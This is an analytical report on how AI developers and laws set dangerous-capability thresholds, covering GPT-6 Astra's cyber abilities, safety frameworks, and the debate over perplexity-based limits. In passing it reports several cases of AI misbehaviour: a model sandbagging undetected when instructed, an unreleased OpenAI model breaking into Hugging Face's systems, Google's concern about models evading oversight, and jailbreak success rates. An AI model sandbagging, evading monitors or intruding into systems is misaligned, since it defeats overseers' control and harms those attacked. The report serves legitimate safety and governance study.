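Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from 2025, a model crossed the main weapons threshold if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic then had to apply stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separated known chemical and biological weapons from new and potentially much more destructive ones. The current version moves the old safety levels to an appendix and relies heavily on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic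 explains how dangerous it thinks its models are, with provision for outside review.

Version 2.2 had no formal threshold for cyberattacks or manipulation. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, it said the policy had not required this. A company can therefore respond to a danger without a formal threshold for it, but outsiders could not have predicted this restriction from the policy.

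### Models that have crossed one

Anthropic applied AI Safety Level 3 to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology that July, also as a precaution, and as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a compliance document from May 2026, describes treating a threshold as crossed when the company cannot rule that out.

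Google sets alert thresholds, which a model should reach before it reaches a critical level. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, but Google judged that the model was still below the critical level. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public in September 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses that model against the critical and tracked CBRN levels separately. A restricted release does not in itself mean that Google found a model had crossed either level.

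The clearest case is GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concludes that the model had reached that level and describes the tests.

Astra scored perfectly on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had been in Astra's training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public only between June and August. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system. Astra found new flaws in both, broke out of the browser's protective sandbox, and combined several operating-system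 flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but it doesn't show that the threshold was met as written, because the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and flaws of every severity. The company evidently judged that success against two difficult targets implied success against many others, which was a reasonable and cautious inference. People had to make that judgment because no test score could have settled the question.

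OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. It had trained the model to refuse more cyber requests, added monitoring that can stop a task, and limited the most advanced functions to selected testers. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting at least one through in eight tries. The refusals are therefore useful mainly alongside the other defences, which include software that looks for suspicious patterns across conversations.

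### Why few thresholds name a kind of reasoning

None of the thresholds in the table mentions deduction, induction or moral reasoning. The Critical level for cyberattacks comes closest to mentioning planning, since a model can reach it by devising and carrying out an attack when given a general goal. But the attack has to work against a hardened target, so the threshold covers planning, technical skill and tools together.

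Companies do use reasoning as supporting evidence. OpenAI's biological tests include troubleshooting laboratory work, which is a form of abductive reasoning. The *Frontier Governance Framework* gives a model that troubleshoots common failures as an example of the lowest biological tier, and a model that helps a novice troubleshoot successfully as an example of the next. Google also expects its assessments to cover general reasoning, tool use and scientific understanding.

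Defining a threshold by the harmful outcome has a large advantage because it accounts for whatever the harm requires besides reasoning ability. For example, a system with the same deductive ability is far better at de-anonymising people who have written a lot.

Thresholds defined by outcomes give little warning. Models got steadily further through AISI's 32-step attack before any finished it, so a company that tracked only complete attacks would have seen no change until a model succeeded. Tests of planning and recovery are more useful as early warnings, set well below the threshold.

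One threshold in Google's framework is based on instrumental reasoning, which means working out which intermediate steps would serve a goal. Google is concerned that a model might work out that evading its overseers would serve a goal. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) had two levels named after instrumental reasoning. Version 3.1 replaced them with a single tracked level, "Stealth and Situational Awareness". A model reaches this level when its instrumental reasoning gives it enough knowledge of its surroundings, and enough ability to get around basic oversight, that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

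This level is about loss of control, in which the threat comes from the model itself. It has some bearing on misuse, because a thief would also want an agent that avoids detection. Reasoning counts toward the level only if it produces stealth and situational awareness. Google then considers the model's propensities and the defences around it before deciding how much risk remains.

OpenAI has a similar category for planning, "Long-range Autonomy", which covers models that can carry out a long series of actions without direction, such as a whole cyberattack. It is only a research category and has no levels of its own. It mainly affects models that have already reached High in another category, for which OpenAI must then report on its safeguards against the model acting on its own.

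### Thresholds in law

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes furthest in listing abilities separately. Companies can follow this voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter names four dangers that developers of the most powerful models must always assess: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. An appendix lists sources of risk to consider, among them "long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising" and a model's ability to reason about itself. It also lists propensities and "affordances" such as access to tools.

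Like the catalogue by Wisakanto and colleagues, the appendix lists planning as something a developer should consider but does not fix a level at which it becomes dangerous. The developer must set the levels by defining measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, or by using another suitable criterion if tiers would not work, and must leave a safety margin. OpenAI has defined tiers for three of the four dangers. It has none for manipulation, arguing that monitoring after release works better than testing before it. The experiment by Velez and colleagues gives that view some support, because a single paid conversation was a poor guide to the effect of ordinary use. But monitoring can only detect manipulation that has already begun.

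California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Developers of these models with annual revenue above \$500 million must publish and follow a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or \$1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The list does not include manipulation or any kind of reasoning.

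The law's cyberattack clause applies only when an AI acts without meaningful human oversight. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported, people reviewed Claude's work and approved the main steps. A similar criminal campaign could do more than \$1 billion in damage and arguably still fall outside the clause, because the criminals supervised the AI.

SB 53's most important contribution is making a company's own thresholds binding. However, the maximum penalty of \$1 million per violation is small, only 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to these duties. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose AI up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

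OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both regimes, using the lower figure of 50 deaths or \$1 billion. Its second and third tiers for biology and cyberattacks repeat the High and Critical levels almost word for word, although a much smaller harm might be expected to require a lower capability threshold. The same descriptions therefore cover harms that differ in cost by a factor of several hundred, which suggests that nobody derived them from the size of the harm.

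Academic proposals cover a wider range of risks. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, covers eight subjects, including deception, discrimination and economic disruption as well as weapons and cyberattacks. Raman and colleagues recommend comparing each model with a suitable base case, leaving a margin for error, and testing how capabilities interact. The last is good advice, because planning an attack may be harmless until the model also gains the technical skill to carry it out. They also want people outside the companies to help set the thresholds, and they aim for "good, not perfect" thresholds because data on rare disasters will always be scarce.

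### From a test score to a decision

OpenAI begins with automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests a model may have crossed the actual danger threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, which can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the danger threshold, or ask for a deeper study such as a laboratory trial or an assessment by outside experts. The group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership decides, overseen by a committee of the board.

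Google's alert thresholds include a safety buffer for progress between one assessment and the next. A simple version subtracts expected progress and possible measurement error from the dangerous score:

$$A = T - g\,t - e.$$

Here $T$ is the score at which the model would be dangerous, $g$ is the expected monthly gain, $t$ is the number of months until the next full test, and $e$ is how much testers may have underestimated the model's score. If $T$ is 60%, models gain three points a month, the next test is four months away, and better elicitation could add ten points, then the alert should trigger at 38%.

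The figures are invented, and $g$ is the hardest to choose, because small gains on each step can cause large jumps in scores on long tasks. A buffer that assumes steady progress would then be too small. Google can also move an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the company finds that the model is still far from the critical level. This is sensible when the first threshold was too cautious, but it would also be an easy way to avoid acting on a warning, so Google should publish its reason for each change.

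The dangerous score $T$ is itself uncertain, because a benchmark measures success at exercises, not the harm that a threshold concerns. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study in which experts used information from Cybench, a set of computer-security exercises, to estimate probabilities in a scenario of real misuse.

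Estimates of this kind can turn a score into an amount of harm. Let $s(b)$ be the experts' estimate of an attack's chance of success when the attackers' model has benchmark result $b$. With $N$ attempts a year and average damage $d$, the expected damage is

$$N \times s(b) \times d.$$

Suppose there are 200 attempts a year and each success causes \$10 million in damage. If a better model raises the chance of success from 1% to 3%, expected annual damage rises from \$20 million to \$60 million. A company or regulator willing to accept \$50 million a year would set its threshold at the benchmark result that experts associate with a 2.5% chance of success.

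With this method, anyone can see which assumption produced the threshold and dispute it. Its weakness is that it relies on experts' estimates. Forecasters greatly overestimated how many beginners would succeed with AI in the eight-week laboratory trial, and an error of that size would change a threshold substantially. Murray and colleagues call the method promising but in need of improvement, and one pilot cannot show that its estimates are accurate.

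Negative results need particular care. Suppose a model fails a task 20 times out of 20. If its true success rate is $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is $(1-p)^{20}$. The highest rate that still gives this result at least 5% of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 14\%.$$

Twenty failures are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a model that succeeds about one time in seven. An attacker with such a model would have a 78% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. To bring the upper limit on the success rate below 1%, testers would need 299 failures in a row. GPT-6 Astra typically used \$429 per attempt on AISI's hardest network, so 299 attempts would cost about \$128,000. A large developer can afford that, but nobody could repeat a laboratory trial that many times.

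More attempts reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but they don't help if the testers gave the model too small a budget or the wrong tools, or if the model underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, when instructed to sandbag, could do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI has no evidence that Astra did this of its own accord, and a model that scores at the Critical level has not hidden all its ability. But the finding makes a low score less reassuring if the next model scores just below a threshold. OpenAI's framework already calls for better elicitation in that case, or for a deliberately high estimate of what the model could do.

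### Vague, self-imposed and changeable

Critics object that the wording is too vague. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, points out that Google's two CBRN levels differ only in whether the harm is "significant" or "severe", and that the framework doesn't explain the difference. It also finds the stealth level vague, because the framework doesn't specify which tests would show that a model had reached it. The commentary still welcomes the tracked levels, because they start the process before the harm becomes severe.

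Google argues in its framework that the science is young and some subjective judgement is unavoidable. This is true of the thresholds, as the Astra decision showed, but it is a weaker reason to keep the tests vague. OpenAI sets its indicative scores before testing but doesn't include them in its framework. Publishing such scores, at least for tests that would not help an attacker, would let outsiders check whether a company had followed its own plan without treating the scores as conclusive.

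The companies also assess their own models. The Michael Dukakis Institute objects that OpenAI both set the "Critical" threshold and did the assessment, and that outsiders can't tell whether "Critical" matches any other developer's level. It also acknowledges that OpenAI disclosed an unusual amount about GPT-6 Astra, including facts against the company's own interest. OpenAI's framework lets the company decide whether a release warrants outside testing, which also depends on suitable testers being available. AISI's tests provide more convincing, independent evidence that Astra was unusually capable, because the model succeeded on AISI's hardest network.

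The most serious complaint is that companies change thresholds as their models approach them, and several changes fit this description. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI had removed manipulation from the framework and loosened its conditions for release. Under the second version, OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first confirm the release, announce the change, judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and remain more protective than the rival. Google also considers what other public models can do, but does not promise to keep stronger safeguards than theirs. Such clauses could soon matter a great deal, because open-weight models as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro are already available.

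If a dangerous model is already freely available, releasing another adds little risk. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them.

Anthropic's central promise was originally to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 no longer contains that commitment in its original form. Anthropic (2026) presents the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more open to scrutiny. The company argued that tests could no longer show clearly which side of a threshold a model was on, and that a pause by one developer would achieve little if less careful ones carried on. The first argument fits the evidence from biology, where models beat experts on written tests but the laboratory trial was inconclusive.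 The second is also plausible, but it would have been equally plausible when Anthropic made the promise in 2023.

OpenAI's 2025 framework anticipated an update before any model reached Critical, but none appeared in time. The company announced a rewrite on 18 August 2026, after the first warning about Astra and before the final decision. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) gives a second cause: another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, adds that the company had dissolved its preparedness team in July and planned to involve outside organisations in the revision.

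It is debatable whether OpenAI kept to its old rule, which required it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI stopped only the work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, paused some training for two weeks, and held back its largest training run until 28 August, while smaller-scale work continued. OpenAI could argue that on 7 August it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and that the safeguards existed by the time it confirmed that level. But its own practice is to treat a threshold as crossed when it can't rule that out, so the halt should have begun on 7 August and covered more of the work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 forum post, had warned that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't state how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

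The threshold did have some effect. OpenAI delayed parts of a flagship model, limited access to its strongest functions, and added monitoring that raises computing costs by about 20%, though some of these changes were due to the Hugging Face breach. The breach also showed that safeguards triggered by a capability threshold depend on someone noticing in time that a model has reached it. Monitoring was not running on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what it could do.

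OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) calls for going beyond the current framework, with stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, arranges protections by stage, from research through internal use to public release. Revising thresholds written in 2023 is reasonable, and better than refusing to revise them. To show that it isn't revising a threshold just to get past an inconvenient limit, a company could keep the old version in force until it publishes the new one, and report for a year how each new model fares under both.

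## A single limit on general ability

Companies set a separate threshold for each subject, and each subject needs its own tests. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a simpler limit, on how capable a model is overall. If deduction, induction, planning and moral reasoning all improve together, one limit could cover them all, and nobody would need to rate each one.

### OpenAI's proposal

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit.

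Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman don't say where the limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. The education researcher Downes (2026), in the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is harsh, but the proposed limit has no number yet, so it can't stop any company.

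The main aim of a limit on general ability is to keep people in control of AI, and misuse is a secondary concern. The limit would still restrict what criminals could do with a model, provided that dangerous abilities rise and fall with general ability.

### What perplexity measures

OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads the text one token at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. If the tokens that actually come next had probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, then

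$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1} \times \frac{1}{p_2} \times \dots \times \frac{1}{p_N}\right)^{1/N}.$$

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three successive correct words, its perplexity is $(2 \times 4 \times 8)^{1/3} = 64^{1/3} = 4$, so its average uncertainty equals that of a choice among four equally likely words. A model that assigned every correct word a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

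Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the pretraining loss because they measure it after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's losses a week before Altman and Brockman's post. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains that OpenAI measures them on its internal source code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

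These differences are larger than they look. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the mathematics model. Over a passage of 100 tokens, the mathematics model would assign the correct text about ten billion times the probability that GPT-3.5 would.

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict and that other methods mostly harness it. Prediction can require reasoning. To predict the name that the detective announces in the last chapter of a mystery, a model has to eliminate the other suspects. But that name is one token in perhaps 100,000. If better deduction raised its probability from 10% to 90%, the average loss per token over the whole book would fall by only about 0.00002 nats. A model could therefore become much better at a rare but important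 kind of inference with almost no change in its average loss.

### Better reasoning at the same perplexity

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but objected that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training.

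A pretrained model's loss does not reflect the ability it later gains from reinforcement learning. Suppose the model can start a hard problem in ten ways, and it picks the only one that works 10% of the time. Rewarding correct answers might raise this to 90%, so the finished model would solve the problem nine times as often. Measuring the finished model's loss instead would not help much, because the model has learned to write good solutions, and loss measures how well it predicts what somebody else wrote. The measurement also gives the model no chance to write out its reasoning before predicting each token.

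Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, relayed in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), show how large this effect has been. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
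| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored higher and beat most virologists on SecureBio's troubleshooting test. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet follow the same pattern, with almost identical losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning became important. For most of that period, a limit on perplexity would have missed the most important change.

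A single limit on general ability would be more useful now, because OpenAI's loss has been falling quickly again since GPT-5.3. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists expert-level cybersecurity among the skills that came with the lower loss. Pachocki proposes limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so Kaplan's figures are a stronger argument against relying on perplexity alone than against using it at all.

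Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much a limit would slow progress. He measured the perplexity of the pretrained models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted the equation

$$\text{capability} = a - bL + 6.9\,t,$$

where $L$ is the loss, $t$ is the release date in years, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. With the loss held fixed, capability on Epoch AI's index still rises by 6.9 points a year, with a plausible range of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress (52%) would have continued under a limit.

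Ivanov concludes that a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. The effect might be smaller, since companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into the later stages. He also doesn't know whether the result applies to the best closed models.

### Cheating, and pressure in the wrong direction

A company could also make its perplexity look worse than it should. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so one Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite, even if the model is extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick, but they could miss a subtler one. It also isn't always clear what counts as cheating. For instance, a company might have a good technical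 reason to train a model to predict several tokens at once, which could also change its perplexity.

Even when no one manipulates the result, perplexity can rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves. Suppose one model always gives the correct word a probability of 40% and a particular wrong word 60%. Its best guess is always wrong, and its perplexity is 2.5. Another model gives the correct word 90% nine times out of ten, but only 0.01% the tenth time. Its best guess is right nine times out of ten, yet its perplexity is about 2.8, which is worse. Developers test on far more text than this and their models are rarely so overconfident, so the effect on a real limit would probably be small.

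Finally, Kaplan objects that limiting pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments (exercises in which a model earns rewards) and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. If so, the limit could make models less safe without making them much less capable.

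Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because they think improving a flawed standard is easier than starting without one. They worry most that researchers would keep discovering better training methods while the limit kept companies from using them. If somebody then stole or leaked those methods, a group outside the agreement could advance very quickly, and it might have no safeguards against misuse.

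Choosing the number is also a problem. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. Part of any text is unpredictable, such as a phone number in a letter, so the loss can't fall to zero. A model that went from 0.8 to 0.7 would have removed half of its avoidable error if the floor were 0.6, but only a fifth if it were 0.3. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but that figure does not show which abilities those would be.

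Training compute is another simple measure, with a similar weakness. Faisal reports that Anthropic used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art. If that count covers every stage of training, these models fall below the threshold in California's SB 53.

### Anthropic's alternative

Kaplan would instead measure a model's general capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. The first measure fixes the largest fault of perplexity, which is that it leaves out whatever reinforcement learning has added. The other two do not directly concern misuse.

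The first measure is based on Epoch AI's index, which uses item response theory. This method gives each model an ability score and each test a difficulty score, so researchers can compare models that took different tests, as long as the tests overlap. Anthropic's version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, according to the technical notes page *Epoch AI*. Scores from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable, and a shared limit would need a shared set of tests.

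The method ranks every model by a single score, whether or not its abilities improve together. If an index averages ten equally weighted tests, it rises by six points when a model's score on one test jumps from 20% to 80%, and also when every score rises by six points. Only the jump on one test might make a model dangerous in the area that test covers.

### Whether the abilities move together

Researchers have looked for groups of abilities with factor analysis, which finds sets of tests on which the same models tend to do well. It treats model $m$'s score on test $j$ as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities plus an error:

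$$s_{mj} = \lambda_{j1} f_{m1} + \dots + \lambda_{jK} f_{mK} + e_{mj}.$$

Here $f_{mk}$ is the model's level of hidden ability $k$, and $\lambda_{jk}$ is how heavily the test depends on that ability. If one ability accounts for nearly all the variation, a single index loses little information.

An early study, Burnell, Hao and colleagues' *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), analysed the performance of 29 models on 27 tasks. Three factors explained most of the variation: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Reasoning was thus already partly separate from predicting text. However, the different kinds of reasoning formed a single factor, which supports giving them one rating. But these models came before reasoning models, and a study can only separate abilities that its tests measure separately.

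More recent work builds a profile of each model's abilities. ADeLe, for example, rates each question's demands on 18 dimensions, usually from 0 to 5. A model's ability on a dimension is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A model at level 4 for logical reasoning but level 2 for knowledge of natural science would probably fail a chemistry question that needs level 3 in both. In tests from 2025, these profiles predicted with about 88% accuracy whether GPT-4o and a large Llama model would answer particular questions correctly. That is useful, but always predicting success would be 80% accurate for a model that answers 80% of questions correctly.

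In the profiles, knowledge depended heavily on a model's size, while reasoning models had clear advantages in logic, in learning and abstraction, and in understanding other people's thoughts. This gives some support to rating reasoning separately from knowledge. It is weaker evidence on whether to rate the kinds of reasoning separately, because logic and abstraction rose together and ADeLe has no scale for planning or moral reasoning.

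Moral reasoning seems the most separate of the four capabilities, given the results of *MoReBench* and the robot tests. *FUSE* found that even knowledge and resistance to misuse were only loosely related. Deduction, induction and planning are probably more closely correlated, since each helps with the others, but no study has measured all four across many current models.

### Models that resemble their neighbours

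Even a strong correlation would not prove that the abilities are one ability. Scores could rise together because companies train their models on much the same text, use similar methods, and reward success at mathematics and programming. Similarly, pupils in their final year of school know more algebra and more French than pupils in their first, so scores in the two subjects rise together across the school. Algebra and French are still different abilities, and if the school stopped teaching French, the scores would soon stop rising together.

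A correlation between abilities across models may mainly reflect that some models have had more training than others. Many models also share a pretrained base or learned from another model's output, so 100 models may provide much less evidence than 100 independent ones would. A company that faces a limit on one measure also has a reason to train differently, so the correlation could fail just when people start to rely on it.

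Some abilities have already proved easy to improve in isolation. In Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments, training models to choose persuasive replies increased their effect on people's opinions more than a tenfold increase in computing did. A political campaign could train an open-weight model this way without changing its pretraining loss.

Researchers could test directly whether reasoning skills improve together by training copies of one model, each on a different skill such as deduction or planning, with the same amount of computing. If practising planning raises a copy's planning score by 20 points and its deduction score by 15, one index would probably capture both gains. If deduction improves by only 2 points, developers can raise the two abilities separately and would need to measure each.

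### How much one index could miss

The value of a single index depends on how closely a dangerous ability follows it. Suppose that both follow the usual bell-shaped distribution across models, with a correlation of $r$. Among models with an average index score, the dangerous ability still varies, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

times its spread across all models. If $r$ is 0.9, about one in 90 of these average models is more than one standard deviation above average in the dangerous ability. If $r$ is 0.5, about one in eight is, which is not much better than the one in six for models chosen without looking at the index.

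If the abilities rise together, a single index could provide early enough warning and would be cheaper than a separate trial for every kind of harm. A regulator could set the limit somewhat low to catch the occasional exception. If the abilities diverge, a limit low enough to catch every dangerous model would also stop many harmless ones, and a higher limit would let some dangerous models through. Setting the right level would also require tests of misuse, because neither perplexity nor an index measures how much a model helps a poisoner or a thief.

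An index score can also omit capability that a model gains after the measurement. Models were much more successful in AISI's cybersecurity tests when they had a larger token budget, but a larger budget doesn't change a model's perplexity or an index score already measured at a smaller budget.

Kaplan observes that a low loss tends to guarantee a certain level of ability, but a high loss does not rule out greater ability. This suggests using a general measure to trigger detailed tests, never as a reason to skip them. A developer could run its full set of misuse tests whenever a model's loss or index score improved by an agreed amount, or whenever it changed its training methods, since that is when the earlier relationship between general ability and a particular danger is most likely to stop holding.
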